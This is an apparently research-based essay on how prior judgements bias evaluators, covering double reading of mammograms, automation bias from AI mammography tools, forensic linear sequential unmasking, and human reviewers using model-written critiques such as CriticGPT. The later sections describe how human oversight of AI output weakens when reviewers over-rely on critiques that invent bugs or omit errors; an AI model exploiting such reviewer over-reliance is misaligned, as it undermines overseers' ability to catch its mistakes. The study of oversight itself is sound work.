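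First readers' recalls were also more accurate in the blinded group. According to Cooper and colleagues' published counts, 15.8% of the women whom first readers recalled in that group had a cancer that the programme went on to detect, compared with 14.5% in the unblinded group. This relative advantage is as large as the one after arbitration, so the higher share of cancers among recalls may have had little to do with what second readers saw. First readers may take more or less care when they know a colleague will see their decision, but the data don't distinguish that effect from a difference between centres.

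The evidence that second readers copied some recalls is stronger. If first readers in the blinded group had recalled more selectively, second readers should have agreed with them more often, but they agreed less. The lower recall rate also held at the six centres that mixed blinded and unblinded reading, with an odds ratio of 0.883. Differences between centres matter less in that comparison, although readers could still choose when to look at the first reading.

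An earlier analysis from the same trial, covering 207,595 women at eight centres in the Midlands, had different results. Blinded second readers were probably more likely than unblinded ones to recall a woman at her first screening, but less likely at later ones. In the larger dataset, blinding was associated with fewer recalls at both. The Midlands analysis counted second readers' own decisions, whereas the odds ratios above describe recalls after arbitration. Still, an effect that can change direction between analyses is hard to estimate as precisely as 8%. In both analyses, the first reader's decision seems to influence the second's.

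### When a single recall is enough

The effect of blinding also depends on how a programme handles disagreements between readers. In 2015, Klompenhouwer and colleagues studied a Dutch programme that recalled every woman about whom the two readers disagreed. Blinding increased recalls from 2.9% to 3.3%. According to Cooper and colleagues' summary, the catch rate rose from 75.5% to 83.1%, and false recalls rose from 2.2% to 2.6% of screenings. d′ therefore rose from about 2.70 to 2.90, so the programme recalled more women and also distinguished cancer from non-cancer somewhat better. Cancers that appeared between screenings fell from 2.1 to 1.5 per 1,000.

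Under the Dutch rule, a second reader can add a recall but cannot cancel one. Unless first readers also changed their behaviour, the higher catch rate must have come from women whom the first reader had not recalled, and unblinded second readers must have been deferring to those decisions. English readers showed no sign of such deference. Readers may need more confidence to contradict a colleague when their own vote is decisive than when it only sends the case to arbitration, but neither study tested this.

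Arbitration would have reduced the gain. When the Dutch researchers later had a third reader settle the disagreements, the catch rate was 76% for blinded reading and 72.7% for unblinded reading, with recall rates of 2.2% and 2.3%. The third reader made these decisions retrospectively, so they did not affect anyone's treatment.

*Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (Coolen, Voogd and colleagues, 2018) shows more clearly how much an independent second reader can add. Thirteen radiologists double-read 99,013 Dutch mammograms without seeing each other's readings, and women were again recalled after every disagreement. First readers recalled 2,928 women, of whom 616 had cancer. Second readers recalled another 612 women and found 82 more cancers, an increase of 13%. The other 530 women did not have cancer, so there were six to seven needless recalls for each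 additional cancer.

Of the invasive cancers that only the second reader caught, 59% were low-grade, compared with 40% of those the first reader caught. Some of them might never have harmed the patient. First readers may have been less careful because they knew someone else would look. If so, 13% overstates what a second reader adds to a radiologist who works alone. The series had no unblinded group, so it cannot show how many of the 82 cancers the second readers would have missed if they had seen the first decision.

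### Drafts written by trainees

A trainee's draft describes the findings as well as any decision to recall, and a consultant can easily start correcting the text instead of reading the scan. Nanapragasam, Bhatnagar and Birchall (2018) reviewed the 100 most recent cases from a specialist neuroradiology service's discrepancy forum, a meeting about reporting errors. Trainees drafted 18% of the service's reports for consultants to check, but those reports accounted for 52% of the errors. If the forum's cases are typical, a checked draft was about five times as likely to contain an error as a report that a consultant wrote alone.

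Nanapragasam and colleagues think confirmation bias is the likely cause, with the draft leading the consultant to overlook plainly visible findings. Other factors could also explain the numbers. Scans outside normal hours made up 18% of the work but 36% of the erroneous reports, so if trainees draft many of the night-time reports, tiredness and haste would account for part of the difference. Drafts also introduce the trainee's own errors, and more of these could reach the final report even if the consultant checked as carefully as ever. Forum cases may not be typical either, since a department that uses such meetings for teaching has a reason to select trainees' cases. Isolating the draft's effect would require consultants to read the same scans with and without it, as radiologists did in the experiments on patient histories.

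### Satisfaction of search

Even a correct earlier finding can make a radiologist more likely to miss a second abnormality, an effect called satisfaction of search. Berbaum and colleagues demonstrated it in 1990 with chest X-rays that showed a real abnormality. Readers missed more of these abnormalities when the researchers added a simulated lung nodule to the otherwise unchanged films.

The term "satisfaction of search" reflects the original explanation, that readers feel satisfied once they have found something and stop looking. The evidence for this is mixed. *Satisfaction of search* (Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes an early experiment in which readers spent as long on films with an added nodule as on films without one. In a later experiment with chest CT, readers spent 9 seconds longer on the slices that contained the nodule and 12 seconds less on all the others, which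 suggests why total time can mislead. Two other explanations are common. Finding one kind of abnormality may prepare the reader to see only more of the same kind, or the first finding may take up attention needed for the second.

Hollingworth and colleagues tested whether people stop searching sooner after finding one target, using photographs of forests with faint hidden faces, some easy to find and some hard. Eighteen radiologists found a hard face 68.5% of the time when it was the only one in the picture, but 50.0% when there was also an easy one. Among 60 people with no radiology experience, the rate fell from 58.3% to 48.1%. When these people missed a hard face, they had searched for about 16.5 seconds if it was alone and 12.8 seconds if they had found an easy one. Those who stopped sooner after finding an easy face also tended to have a larger drop in how often they found the hard one.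 The pictures were not medical images and the sample of radiologists was small, but stopping early does seem to be part of the reason people missed hard faces in this task.

The effect may have changed over time in ordinary chest X-rays. In *Satisfaction of Search in Chest Radiography 2015*, Berbaum, Krupinski and colleagues (2015) had 20 radiologists read 64 digital X-rays with and without an added nodule. The nodule didn't change how well they distinguished films with other abnormalities from films without them, but it made them more reluctant to report those abnormalities. When the researchers reanalysed the early studies, they found both a loss of accuracy and the same reluctance. Even if only the reluctance remains, the patient may be no better off, since an abnormality left out of the report may go untreated just like one the radiologist never noticed.

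In Berbaum's *The Influence of a Vocalized Checklist on Detection of Multiple Abnormalities*, readers searched using a checklist that they spoke aloud, but an added nodule still made them reluctant to report anything else.

Pointing out the first abnormality didn't help readers find the others either. In *Does Computer-Aided Diagnosis for Lung Tumors Change Satisfaction of Search*, Berbaum, Caldwell and colleagues (2007) gave 16 readers computer prompts that always pointed to the added nodule and nothing else. Readers reported more nodules than in an earlier experiment without prompts (49 compared with 43). For the other abnormalities, the area under the ROC curve was 0.68 without an added nodule and 0.65 with one. That loss was not significantly different from the loss in earlier experiments, so the prompts did not clearly narrow the search any further. But there was also no sign that pointing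 out the nodules left readers with more attention for everything else. If anything, readers were even more reluctant to report other abnormalities, which Berbaum and colleagues think may mean that they searched less for them.

### Wrong suggestions from AI

The prompts in that experiment were never wrong. Today's AI systems for mammography can miss cancers and mark healthy tissue, so experimenters can also test how bad advice affects readers. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it.

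The best-known experiment dates from 2023, when Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The readers thought that the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the results by experience:

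| Readers | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These gaps probably overstate how much the readers over-relied on the suggestions, because they compare wrong suggestions with right ones, and some of the readers would have got some of the mammograms wrong unaided. A wrong category also doesn't necessarily mean a missed cancer, and the researchers chose how often the suggestions would be wrong. The experiment is better evidence that experience reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it.

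In July 2026, a University of Nottingham team published a test of mammogram reading with and without a commercial AI system. *Automation bias in action*, by Taib, Partridge and colleagues, describes how ten readers from the NHS screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without AI and again with AI six weeks later, while cameras tracked their eyes. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the readers' median detection rate on 14 cancers that the AI had missed fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. On 14 healthy cases that the AI had wrongly marked, the share that readers correctly cleared rose from 21% to 39%.

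The AI therefore did more harm when it missed something than when it raised a false alarm. A reader can examine a marked spot and dismiss it, but has nothing to examine when the AI marks nothing. The student pilots in the drone simulator seem to have made the same mistake when they assumed that all was well because the alarm was silent. More surprisingly, false marks made readers less likely to recall healthy women. In one such case, six of the ten readers marked something suspicious without AI and only two did with it, even though the AI had marked three areas. The low suspicion scores the AI gave those areas, 10% and 35%, may have reassured the readers.

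Both changes reflect fewer recalls. Readers always had the AI in the second session, and no group read the cases twice without it, so some of the effect could be a general reluctance to recall on a second reading. On the cancers that the AI missed, readers fixed their gaze 0.44 times per second with AI and 0.47 times without it, a difference that seems too small to explain why the catch rate nearly halved. Perhaps readers looked at many of the cancers and decided that they were harmless, but the eye movements do not settle this. The AI missed 14 of the 40 cancers, a high share, so the experiment shows how readers respond to an AI's misses but not how often they will meet one in practice.

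The same shift of attention can help when the AI is right. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* describes a 2025 study in which AI made readers more accurate. With AI, they spent more time on the areas it flagged and less on the rest of the breast. Jessie Gommers, who led the study, acknowledges in RSNA's *AI Spots More Lesions on Mammograms* that relying too much on AI could lead to missed cancers, but she considers the risk relatively low because several studies have found AI as good as radiologists at reading mammograms. Better AI would make fewer errors for readers to repeat, but readers might also trust it more, as the pilots did with the perfect alarm, and catch a smaller share of the errors that remain.

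Another proposal is for the AI to indicate how reliable its own reading is. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports on such a system for mammograms, with a sensitivity of 93%. The proposal needs to make readers better at rejecting wrong advice, and that figure doesn't measure whether it does.

### Judging first and seeing the AI's opinion second

In some experiments, readers judge a case on their own before seeing the AI's opinion. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants interpreted X-rays, then saw the AI's feedback and could change their answers. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. For students, the gain was 13.0 points and the loss 9.6. At these rates, the feedback would improve participants' average accuracy if the AI were right in more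 than about 26% of cases, or 42% for students. But the losses matter more for a reader whose job is to catch the AI's mistakes.

Both losses are far smaller than the drop in Nottingham, perhaps partly because participants had already committed to an answer. But the tasks, readers and AI systems also differed, and only an experiment that assigned the order at random could show how much the order matters. Readers changed their minds more easily in a study from Milan, where radiologists followed deliberately incorrect AI recommendations in about a third of cases, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*.

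Time pressure may worsen the bias that an AI's suggestions introduce. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Aubreville, 2026), a pathology experiment, 28 experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue, once alone and once with AI. The AI improved their performance overall, but wrong advice overturned correct independent judgements at a rate of 7%. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but the experts' estimates moved further towards the AI's number, and heavier reliance on the AI was associated with larger drops in performance. More experienced experts relied on it less.

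A reader who makes an early judgement may still not look at the image again. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists assessed mammograms and then reassessed them with AI. When they changed the BI-RADS category, it was sometimes because the AI had drawn their attention to a finding they had overlooked, and sometimes because they trusted it more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence, it was usually because they trusted the AI, which gave them no new evidence from the mammogram.

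### The Swedish trial

AI usually appears to help readers when results are averaged over its right and wrong answers. In *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, Zhao, Packer and colleagues pooled 23 experiments in which readers diagnosed cancer with and without AI. Readers caught 67% of cancers without AI and 79% with it, and their false alarm rate fell from 18% to 13%. Because both rates improved, readers had become better at telling cancers from other cases, not merely more willing to report cancer. However, there were concerns about bias in half of the 34 studies in the full review, and on average about half of the cases in a study were cancers, a far higher share than in screening.

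Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, provide stronger evidence from ordinary practice. They randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to standard double reading or to screening with AI support. Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, and the false alarm rate was 1.5% in both groups. Between screenings, 1.55 women per 1,000 in the AI group and 1.76 in the other received a cancer diagnosis. That difference could easily be chance, but the results were enough to rule out the AI group doing worse by more than the 20% margin the researchers had set in advance.

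In this trial, the AI marked suspicious areas for the radiologists and also sorted the examinations into those that one radiologist would read and those that two would read. The extra cancers detected are therefore not the effect of information alone. Sorting could raise the detection rate even if no radiologist saw a mark, because it can direct second readings to the women who need them most. If radiologists know how the AI sorted an examination, they also have some idea of the AI's assessment before they look. A third group, in which the AI sorted the examinations but showed the radiologists nothing, would have separated the effect of sorting from the effect of information.

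Radiologists could also catch more cancers overall while relying far too heavily on the AI. Suppose an AI flags 90% of cancers, and radiologists catch 85% of the cancers it flags but only 39% of those it misses, as in Nottingham. They would catch about 80% of all cancers, almost exactly the Swedish figure and well above the 73.8% for standard double reading. Yet they could still be catching far fewer of the cancers the AI missed than they would have unaided. To find out whether this happens, researchers would have to compare catch rates with and without AI support separately for the cancers the AI flags and those it misses.

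## Forensic examiners who record a judgement before reading the case file

Some forensic laboratories control the order in which examiners receive information about a case. A fingerprint examiner compares a trace, often a faint or smudged print from a crime scene, with a reference print from a known person, and decides whether the same finger made both. The case file may also contain a confession, an alibi or a colleague's conclusion, and knowing about these can change what the examiner sees in the prints.

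The FBI made this kind of error after the Madrid train bombings, when its senior examiners were "100%" certain that a fingerprint from the scene belonged to Brandon Mayfield, an innocent lawyer from Oregon. Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues (2022) explain in *A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions* that a computer search had picked out Mayfield's print as similar, and the examiners analysed the two prints side by side without first studying each one alone. The examiners who verified the match knew the first examiner's conclusion.

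### Five experts and a false story

In *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications*, Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006) used the Mayfield error to mislead five fingerprint experts, who had an average of 17 years' experience. A colleague gave each expert a pair of prints and said it was the pair that the FBI had wrongly matched. It was actually a pair that the same expert had declared a match in a real investigation about five years earlier. Two other experts, who did not know about the study, had since confirmed the match. The five had agreed to be tested at some point within a year, but did not know that this was the test. They had unlimited time and were told to ignore the background information.

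Only one of them called the prints a match again. Three said the prints definitely did not match, and another said there was too little information to decide.

The study tested only five experts, so the share of experts who would change their minds could be anywhere from about 28% to over 99%. It also had no control group that judged old prints again without the story. Quigley-McBride and colleagues cite another study, in which experts who examined the same prints twice reached different conclusions 10% of the time. If that rate applied here, the chance of four or more changes would be about 1 in 2,000, and even at a rate of 30% it would be only 3%. Ordinary inconsistency is therefore an unlikely explanation. But the story was unusually strong, because it gave the experts a wrong answer they thought was correct, rather than just background such as a patient's history.

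### What later studies found

Weaker suggestions seem to have smaller effects. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes another early experiment, in which fingerprint examiners changed 17% of their own earlier judgements when they believed the suspect had confessed or had an alibi. This is not far above the 10% changed in ordinary repeat examinations, although those involved different prints and examiners.

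Context does not always lead to errors. In *Testing potential contextual bias effects during verification stage* (2009), fingerprint specialists who received extraneous information while verifying a comparison became more reluctant to declare a match. They reached fewer definite conclusions and fewer wrong ones than a control group. This looks more like a change in how much evidence they required than a loss of ability to tell matching prints from non-matching ones.

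*The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* cites a systematic review by Cooper and Meterko, which identified 29 studies across 14 forensic disciplines that demonstrated confirmation bias. The problem therefore extends beyond fingerprints, but a count of positive studies does not show how large the effect usually is.

*Science, evidence, law, and justice* describes Bill Thompson's model of how an examiner's threshold for declaring a match affects convictions. If irrelevant information lowers the threshold, the risk of convicting an innocent person can rise markedly. Thompson was replying to people who argue that context makes forensic conclusions more accurate, much as a patient's history can help a radiologist. Dror (2025) adds in *Biased and Biasing* that the court may count the same evidence twice. For example, jurors may hear from an eyewitness and then from a DNA examiner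 whose conclusion was influenced by knowing what the eyewitness said.

An Oregon court applied similar reasoning in April 2024. It barred the prosecution from presenting evidence that a second firearms examiner had verified the first one's conclusions, because the second examiner had known those conclusions beforehand.

### Linear sequential unmasking

Instructions to ignore the context did not protect four of the five experts in 2006, so forensic scientists have tried to control when examiners receive it. Dror, Thompson and Meissner (2015) and four co-authors set out a procedure called linear sequential unmasking in *Context Management Toolbox*, building on a 2008 proposal for DNA analysis. It works as follows:

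1. The examiner studies the trace alone and documents its features.
2. The examiner records how confident they are in that analysis.
3. The examiner sees the reference material and makes the comparison.
4. Other relevant but potentially biasing information comes as late as possible, and only if the examiner needs it. A case manager can withhold irrelevant information altogether.
5. The examiner documents any change to the first analysis.

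The first step matters because seeing a reference print can affect how an examiner judges the crime-scene print. Fraser-Mackenzie, Dror and Wertheim found in *Cognitive and Contextual Influences in Determination of Latent Fingerprint Suitability* that examiners were more likely to call a crime-scene print suitable for comparison when they saw it beside a reference print that did not match. This happened even with highly unsuitable crime-scene prints.

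The 2008 version let examiners change their first analysis without limit, as long as they documented the changes. Dror and colleagues thought this made bias visible without preventing it, and suggested three limits. A laboratory could cap the number of changes, or let examiners add features but not delete them. It could also let them revise uncertain judgements fairly freely, but forbid changes to confident ones or require a blind review of any such change. The third option is the most attractive, because a reference print can reveal a real oversight, and an examiner who was unsure at first has a better reason to change their mind.

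Dror and Kukucka extended the method in 2021 to forensic work that does not involve comparing patterns. Their version orders information by its biasing power (how strongly it suggests a conclusion), objectivity (how little its meaning depends on who reads it) and relevance (how essential it is to the task). The least biasing, most objective and most relevant information comes first. For example, according to *Operation makalu air crash*, someone identifying a body from its teeth should learn what fillings the missing person had before any past gum disease.

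Quigley-McBride and colleagues turned these properties into a worksheet with ratings from 1 to 5, on which high numbers are reasons to delay or withhold the information. Their suggested ratings include the following:

| Information | Biasing power | Subjectivity | Irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace from the crime scene | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Suspect's sample, for comparison with the trace | 4 | 4 | 1 |
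| Rankings from a fingerprint database | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Another examiner's decision | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Suspect's confession | 5 | 3 | 5 |

The order is clear for the trace and the confession, but the properties can conflict. The suspect's sample is as biasing as a colleague's decision, yet the examiner cannot do the job without it. For the database rankings, Quigley-McBride and colleagues suggest that a second analyst run the search and shuffle the candidates. The main examiner would see the rankings only after a first analysis and would have to justify any change they prompt. The worksheet does not specify how relevant information must be to outweigh a given amount of biasing power, so laboratories have to choose their own cut-offs.

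Both papers support the procedure with evidence that context biases examiners. This evidence does not show whether the procedure makes their conclusions more accurate. Some experiments with AI advice come closer to testing that, because they compare people who judge before seeing the advice with people who see it immediately.

### Deciding before seeing an AI's advice

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three "cognitive forcing" designs, meant to make people think before accepting an AI's suggestion. In the study, 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals, picked out the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a substitute. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others answered first and could then revise, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or saw it only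 if they clicked a button.

| Help from the AI | Picked the right ingredient, all meals | Picked it when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 49% |
| Suggestion shown at once | 56% | 8% |
| Forcing designs, combined | 57% | 27% |

The forcing designs recovered almost half of the accuracy that people lost to wrong AI suggestions, and did not reduce overall accuracy. But when the AI was wrong, participants still did much worse than without its help. The three designs did not differ significantly, so it is unclear whether writing down an answer helps more than having to wait.

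Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than immediate suggestions (2.95 compared with 2.64 on a five-point scale). When the AI was wrong, people who enjoy demanding mental work also improved more at choosing the best overall substitution. Their success rate rose from 2% to 11%, while the others' rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance.

In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested the effect of order more directly. Nineteen veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's results together with the image, and eight saw them only after recording their own diagnoses, which they could then revise. The researchers judged accuracy against the majority view of at least ten other radiologists.

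Radiologists who saw the AI's results immediately reported 71% of the findings it flagged, compared with 65% for those who judged first. Overall results were nearly identical, with catch rates of 84% and 83% and false alarm rates of 8% and 9%. The effects of right and wrong advice partly cancelled out. For the findings with the most reliable standard, immediate advice was associated with higher accuracy when the AI was right (96% compared with 94%) and lower accuracy when it was wrong (62% compared with 66%). These differences are small for a study of this limited size, and the AI was right far more often than wrong.

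The radiologists who judged first changed only 70 of their 10,560 judgements, and about 5% of those that had differed from the AI's. Judging first therefore protected them from some of the AI's bad advice, but it also led them to ignore good advice, and the AI was more accurate than they were.

Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, so there was no sign that recording a first judgement slowed the radiologists down, but times varied so much that the study could have missed a difference of a minute. Those who judged first were less inclined to say that the AI had made them faster, giving this an average rating of 2.5 out of 7, compared with 4.2 in the other group. They also called the AI useful for 17% of images, compared with 36%. A commentator in *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* (Communications of the ACM) suggests that professionals in high-stakes fields may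 tolerate this kind of inconvenience better than consumers do. These ratings give little support to that idea, although the radiologists knew that no animal's treatment depended on their answers.

Many experiments on AI advice ask people to record a judgement, see the advice and then give a final judgement, simply because this order lets researchers measure how much people change their answers. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) is a recent example. If recording a judgement first makes people harder to sway, such experiments may understate how much people would rely on an AI whose answer appeared first.

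An early answer from an AI can also remove doubt that an evaluator ought to report. In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants answered "I don't know" 35% of the time without AI advice and 1% of the time with it. When participants had money at stake, the figures were 39% and 7%. This is a good reason to record confidence before any advice arrives, as linear sequential unmasking requires, because otherwise nobody can tell afterwards that the evaluator was unsure.

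### Keeping the two judgements separate

In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) go further and never show the AI's answer to the person as advice. A human and an AI judge each case independently, and a second human breaks the tie if they disagree. This method was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice in every dataset in the study, which Berger and colleagues attribute to people's limited ability to tell good advice from bad.

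The final answer may still be a poor check on the AI. Suppose each human is right 70% of the time, the AI is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. The tie-break raises accuracy to about 83%. But when the AI is wrong, both humans have to be right to overrule it, which happens only 49% of the time. A single human working alone would disagree with the AI in 70% of the cases where the AI is wrong. Someone looking for the AI's errors should therefore examine every disagreement, including those the second human settles in the AI's favour.

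### Adding a guided second search

Radiopaedia, an online radiology reference, advises readers to form their own interpretation before they look at an earlier report or an AI's findings. It also advises them to review the images before the reason for the scan, which conflicts with Berbaum's 1994 result that a patient's history supplied after viewing did not significantly improve detection.

Guidance about where to look may add little for a fingerprint examiner, who usually has a small area to study and can take as long as needed. It is more useful to a radiologist with a whole chest film or an accountant with two pages of calculations, because they have more to search.

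As a compromise, the evaluator could search alone, record the result, and then search the whole item again with the prior reasoning. In the break-even example, the accountant caught 50% of all errors alone and 70% when starting with a critique that covered 60% of the errors.

Now suppose the accountant searches alone before reading the critique, then searches again with it and may add errors to the list but not remove any. The accountant keeps the half of the errors not mentioned in the critique that they found alone. If the second search raises the catch rate for the mentioned errors to 90%, as the critique did in the earlier example, the accountant catches 74% of all the errors. With a poor critique that mentions only 10% of the errors, the accountant catches 54%, compared with 45% when they read the critique first.

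The gain nearly disappears if the second search is cursory. If the accountant accepted only 5% of the missed errors that the critique mentioned, about the rate at which the veterinary radiologists revised their disagreements, the better critique would raise the total found from 50% to 51.5%. Those radiologists often spent little time on the AI's results, so their experiment does not show what a thorough second search would find. False alarms would also accumulate if the accountant could never withdraw an objection, which is another reason to let them change judgements they were unsure of at the start.

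A second person could do the guided search instead, since they would have no earlier answer to defend. This resembles blinded double reading, except that one reader would have the extra information. With a model judge, a developer could run the guided search in a new session that doesn't contain the first verdict. Either arrangement roughly doubles the work. Limiting the second search to cases where the first judgement conflicts with the prior reasoning would take less work, but it would not find errors that both had missed.

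## Reviewers given critiques written by a model

A guided search needs a critique, and language models can now write one for almost any piece of work. But a model's critique may describe errors that do not exist. It also gives only the case against the work, unlike a pair of opposing critiques or evidence shown without a verdict.

### Flaws in summaries

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) asked labellers (people paid to assess text) to list as many flaws as they could in short summaries. Some worked alone. Others saw up to eight critiques from a model, each with the model's estimate of how helpful it was, and could adopt a critique with one click and then edit it. The model had written a third of the summaries. People had written another third honestly and the final third with a deliberately hidden flaw.

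Labellers who saw the model's critiques reported about 50% more flaws than unaided labellers and took only slightly longer. For every ten flaws an unaided labeller reported, an assisted one reported roughly ten from the model and five of their own. Assisted labellers edited only 15.3% of the critiques they adopted.

Some of those extra flaws may not have been real. The misleading summaries can be used to check this, because the people who wrote them knew what they had hidden and also judged whether the labellers' other complaints were valid.

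| Misleading summaries | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Labellers found the hidden flaw | 27% | 45% |
| Valid complaints per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Share of complaints that were valid | 73% | 71% |

The critiques clearly helped labellers find real flaws. The share of complaints that were valid hardly changed, but labellers made more complaints, so the number of invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary. All these summaries were faulty, so the false alarm rate for sound work is unknown and d′ cannot be calculated.

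Labellers found fault with 78% of the model's summaries when they had critiques and 54% when they did not. Some of that increase could be because critiques made labellers more willing to complain. Minor complaints increased the most, though labellers also reported more major and critical flaws.

### Training CriticGPT on planted bugs

Two years later, another OpenAI team tried the same idea on computer code. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family that quotes parts of an answer and comments on what is wrong with each. The training worked as follows:

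1. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written. They described each bug as if they had caught it in a review, and checked that an existing critic missed it in at least one of three attempts.
2. The same contractors compared three model critiques of the altered code with one based on their own description. They rated whether each critique included the planted bug, missed anything severe, invented a problem or made trivial complaints ("nitpicks"), and how good it was overall.
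3. The researchers trained a second model, the reward model, to predict the overall ratings.
4. They trained the critic to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

A planted bug gives the contractor something definite to check a critique against. Contractors agreed less about critiques of unaltered code, and critics trained only on those ratings performed much worse. But planted bugs are not typical of a model's own mistakes, so McAleese and colleagues also tested the critics on natural bugs that an earlier rater had caught, which were less severe and easier for people to find.

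After training, the researchers added a search procedure. It makes the critic quote a passage and comment on it, generates four continuations, keeps the best two and repeats this for four rounds. From the resulting 28 critiques, it picks the one with the highest value of

reward score + length modifier × number of passages quoted.

Suppose one critique quotes two passages and has a reward score of 3.0, while another quotes five and scores 2.4. With a modifier of 0.1 per quoted passage, the shorter critique wins by 3.2 to 2.9, but with a modifier of 0.3, the longer one wins by 3.9 to 3.6. Longer critiques included more real bugs, but also more invented bugs and nitpicks, so changing the modifier is much like moving the criterion in signal detection theory. McAleese and colleagues did not know which setting would be best for training future models, because finding out would have required a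 separate, expensive round of training for each.

### Reviews that start from the model's text

In the assisted condition, the contractor's review form already contained the critic's comments. The contractor could keep, edit or delete them and add new ones. Agreeing was the easiest option, because keeping a comment took no action, while adding one required finding and describing a bug. The unaided contractors had a good chance to do well, since they had a median of five years' experience with the programming language, spent a median of about 50 minutes on each answer and could run the code.

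CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught substantially more of the planted bugs than the unaided contractors did. The paper charts these catch rates but does not give the percentages. Raters who did not know who had written each critique preferred CriticGPT's to the contractors' more than 80% of the time on planted bugs and 63% of the time on natural ones.

Raters preferred critiques by a contractor working with CriticGPT to those by an unaided contractor 60% of the time on naturally occurring bugs, which was no more often than they preferred critiques by CriticGPT alone. The teams caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and more than unaided contractors. They reported fewer invented bugs and nitpicks than CriticGPT alone but more than unaided contractors.

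The contractors apparently helped mainly by removing false complaints. They often kept the model's comments unchanged or deleted them, and less often edited them or added their own.

Reviewers can find it hard to decide which comments to delete when a critique mixes good and bad ones. In one example, ChatGPT wrote code meant to block access to files outside a specific folder. CriticGPT correctly pointed out that the code only checked how the file's path began, so files in a folder with a similar name could get through. In the same critique, it exaggerated the seriousness of other issues.

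OpenAI acknowledges in *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) that the contractors who rate answers sometimes make mistakes after seeing bugs that the model made up in its critiques. This is over-reliance, but OpenAI doesn't report how often it happens.

McAleese and colleagues also tried a version of CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that a first rater had called "flawless", most of which were not code. When it found a problem, a person reviewed the answer using the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer said the critique included a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Second raters without critiques gave "flawless" answers similarly low ratings only 6% of the time.

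That gap probably overstates the benefit. The 24% covers only answers that the critic objected to, which presumably contained more problems than average. Some of the lower ratings could also have been false alarms caused by the critique, and there was no independent standard to check them against.

### Choosing the program that works

Another experiment in the same paper had such a standard. Contractors saw two solutions to a difficult programming problem, one that passed a set of tests and one that failed. They had 20 minutes to pick the one that passed and could not run the code. The assisted contractors also received a critique of each solution.

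Exactly one of the two solutions was faulty, so contractors could not choose better just by becoming equally suspicious of both. The critiques did not significantly improve the contractors' choices.

The critic was an early version without the search procedure, and it could not spot the bugs in these solutions. The result is therefore weak evidence of what effect a critique that found the bugs would have had. But this is the paper's most direct test of whether critiques improve a reviewer's judgement, and the favourable results come from less direct measures.

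### Errors that the critique leaves out

Neither OpenAI paper reports whether reviewers given a critique miss more of the errors it omits than unaided reviewers do, so their evidence on whether critiques narrow a reviewer's search is indirect.

The labellers in Saunders and colleagues' experiment reported about half as many flaws of their own when they had critiques. That number would fall somewhat even if they searched just as thoroughly, because the model had already listed some of the flaws they would have found. With critiques, they also reported slightly more valid "novel" flaws (0.24 per summary, compared with 0.18), which apparently means flaws other than the hidden one. But this difference is smaller than its margin of error, and the novel flaws could also have come from the model.

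The CriticGPT results give more reason to suspect narrowing. Suppose a critic catches 70% of bugs and a contractor working alone catches 40%, independently of which ones the critic catches. If the contractor keeps all the critic's correct comments and searches the rest of the code as well as before, they should find 40% of the remaining bugs, for a team total of 82%. The real teams did no better than the critic alone. The contractors may have stopped searching, but it's also possible that the bugs the critic missed were too hard for them, or that they deleted some of its correct comments.

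If a model's critique mentions no other flaws, that is weak evidence that the rest of the work is sound. Saunders and colleagues found that their model was better at recognising flawed summaries than at pointing out what was wrong with them, so it could fail to mention a flaw even when it had some indication that the summary was bad.

*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to a direct test. The researchers planted 48 issues, including bugs, duplicated code and misleading documentation, in 12 short programs and collected 72 reviews from 29 developers. For a third of the reviews, the developers had no earlier review to work from. For another third, they started from a review by GPT-4. For the rest, they started from a review that they believed was automatically generated and that listed all the planted issues and nothing else.

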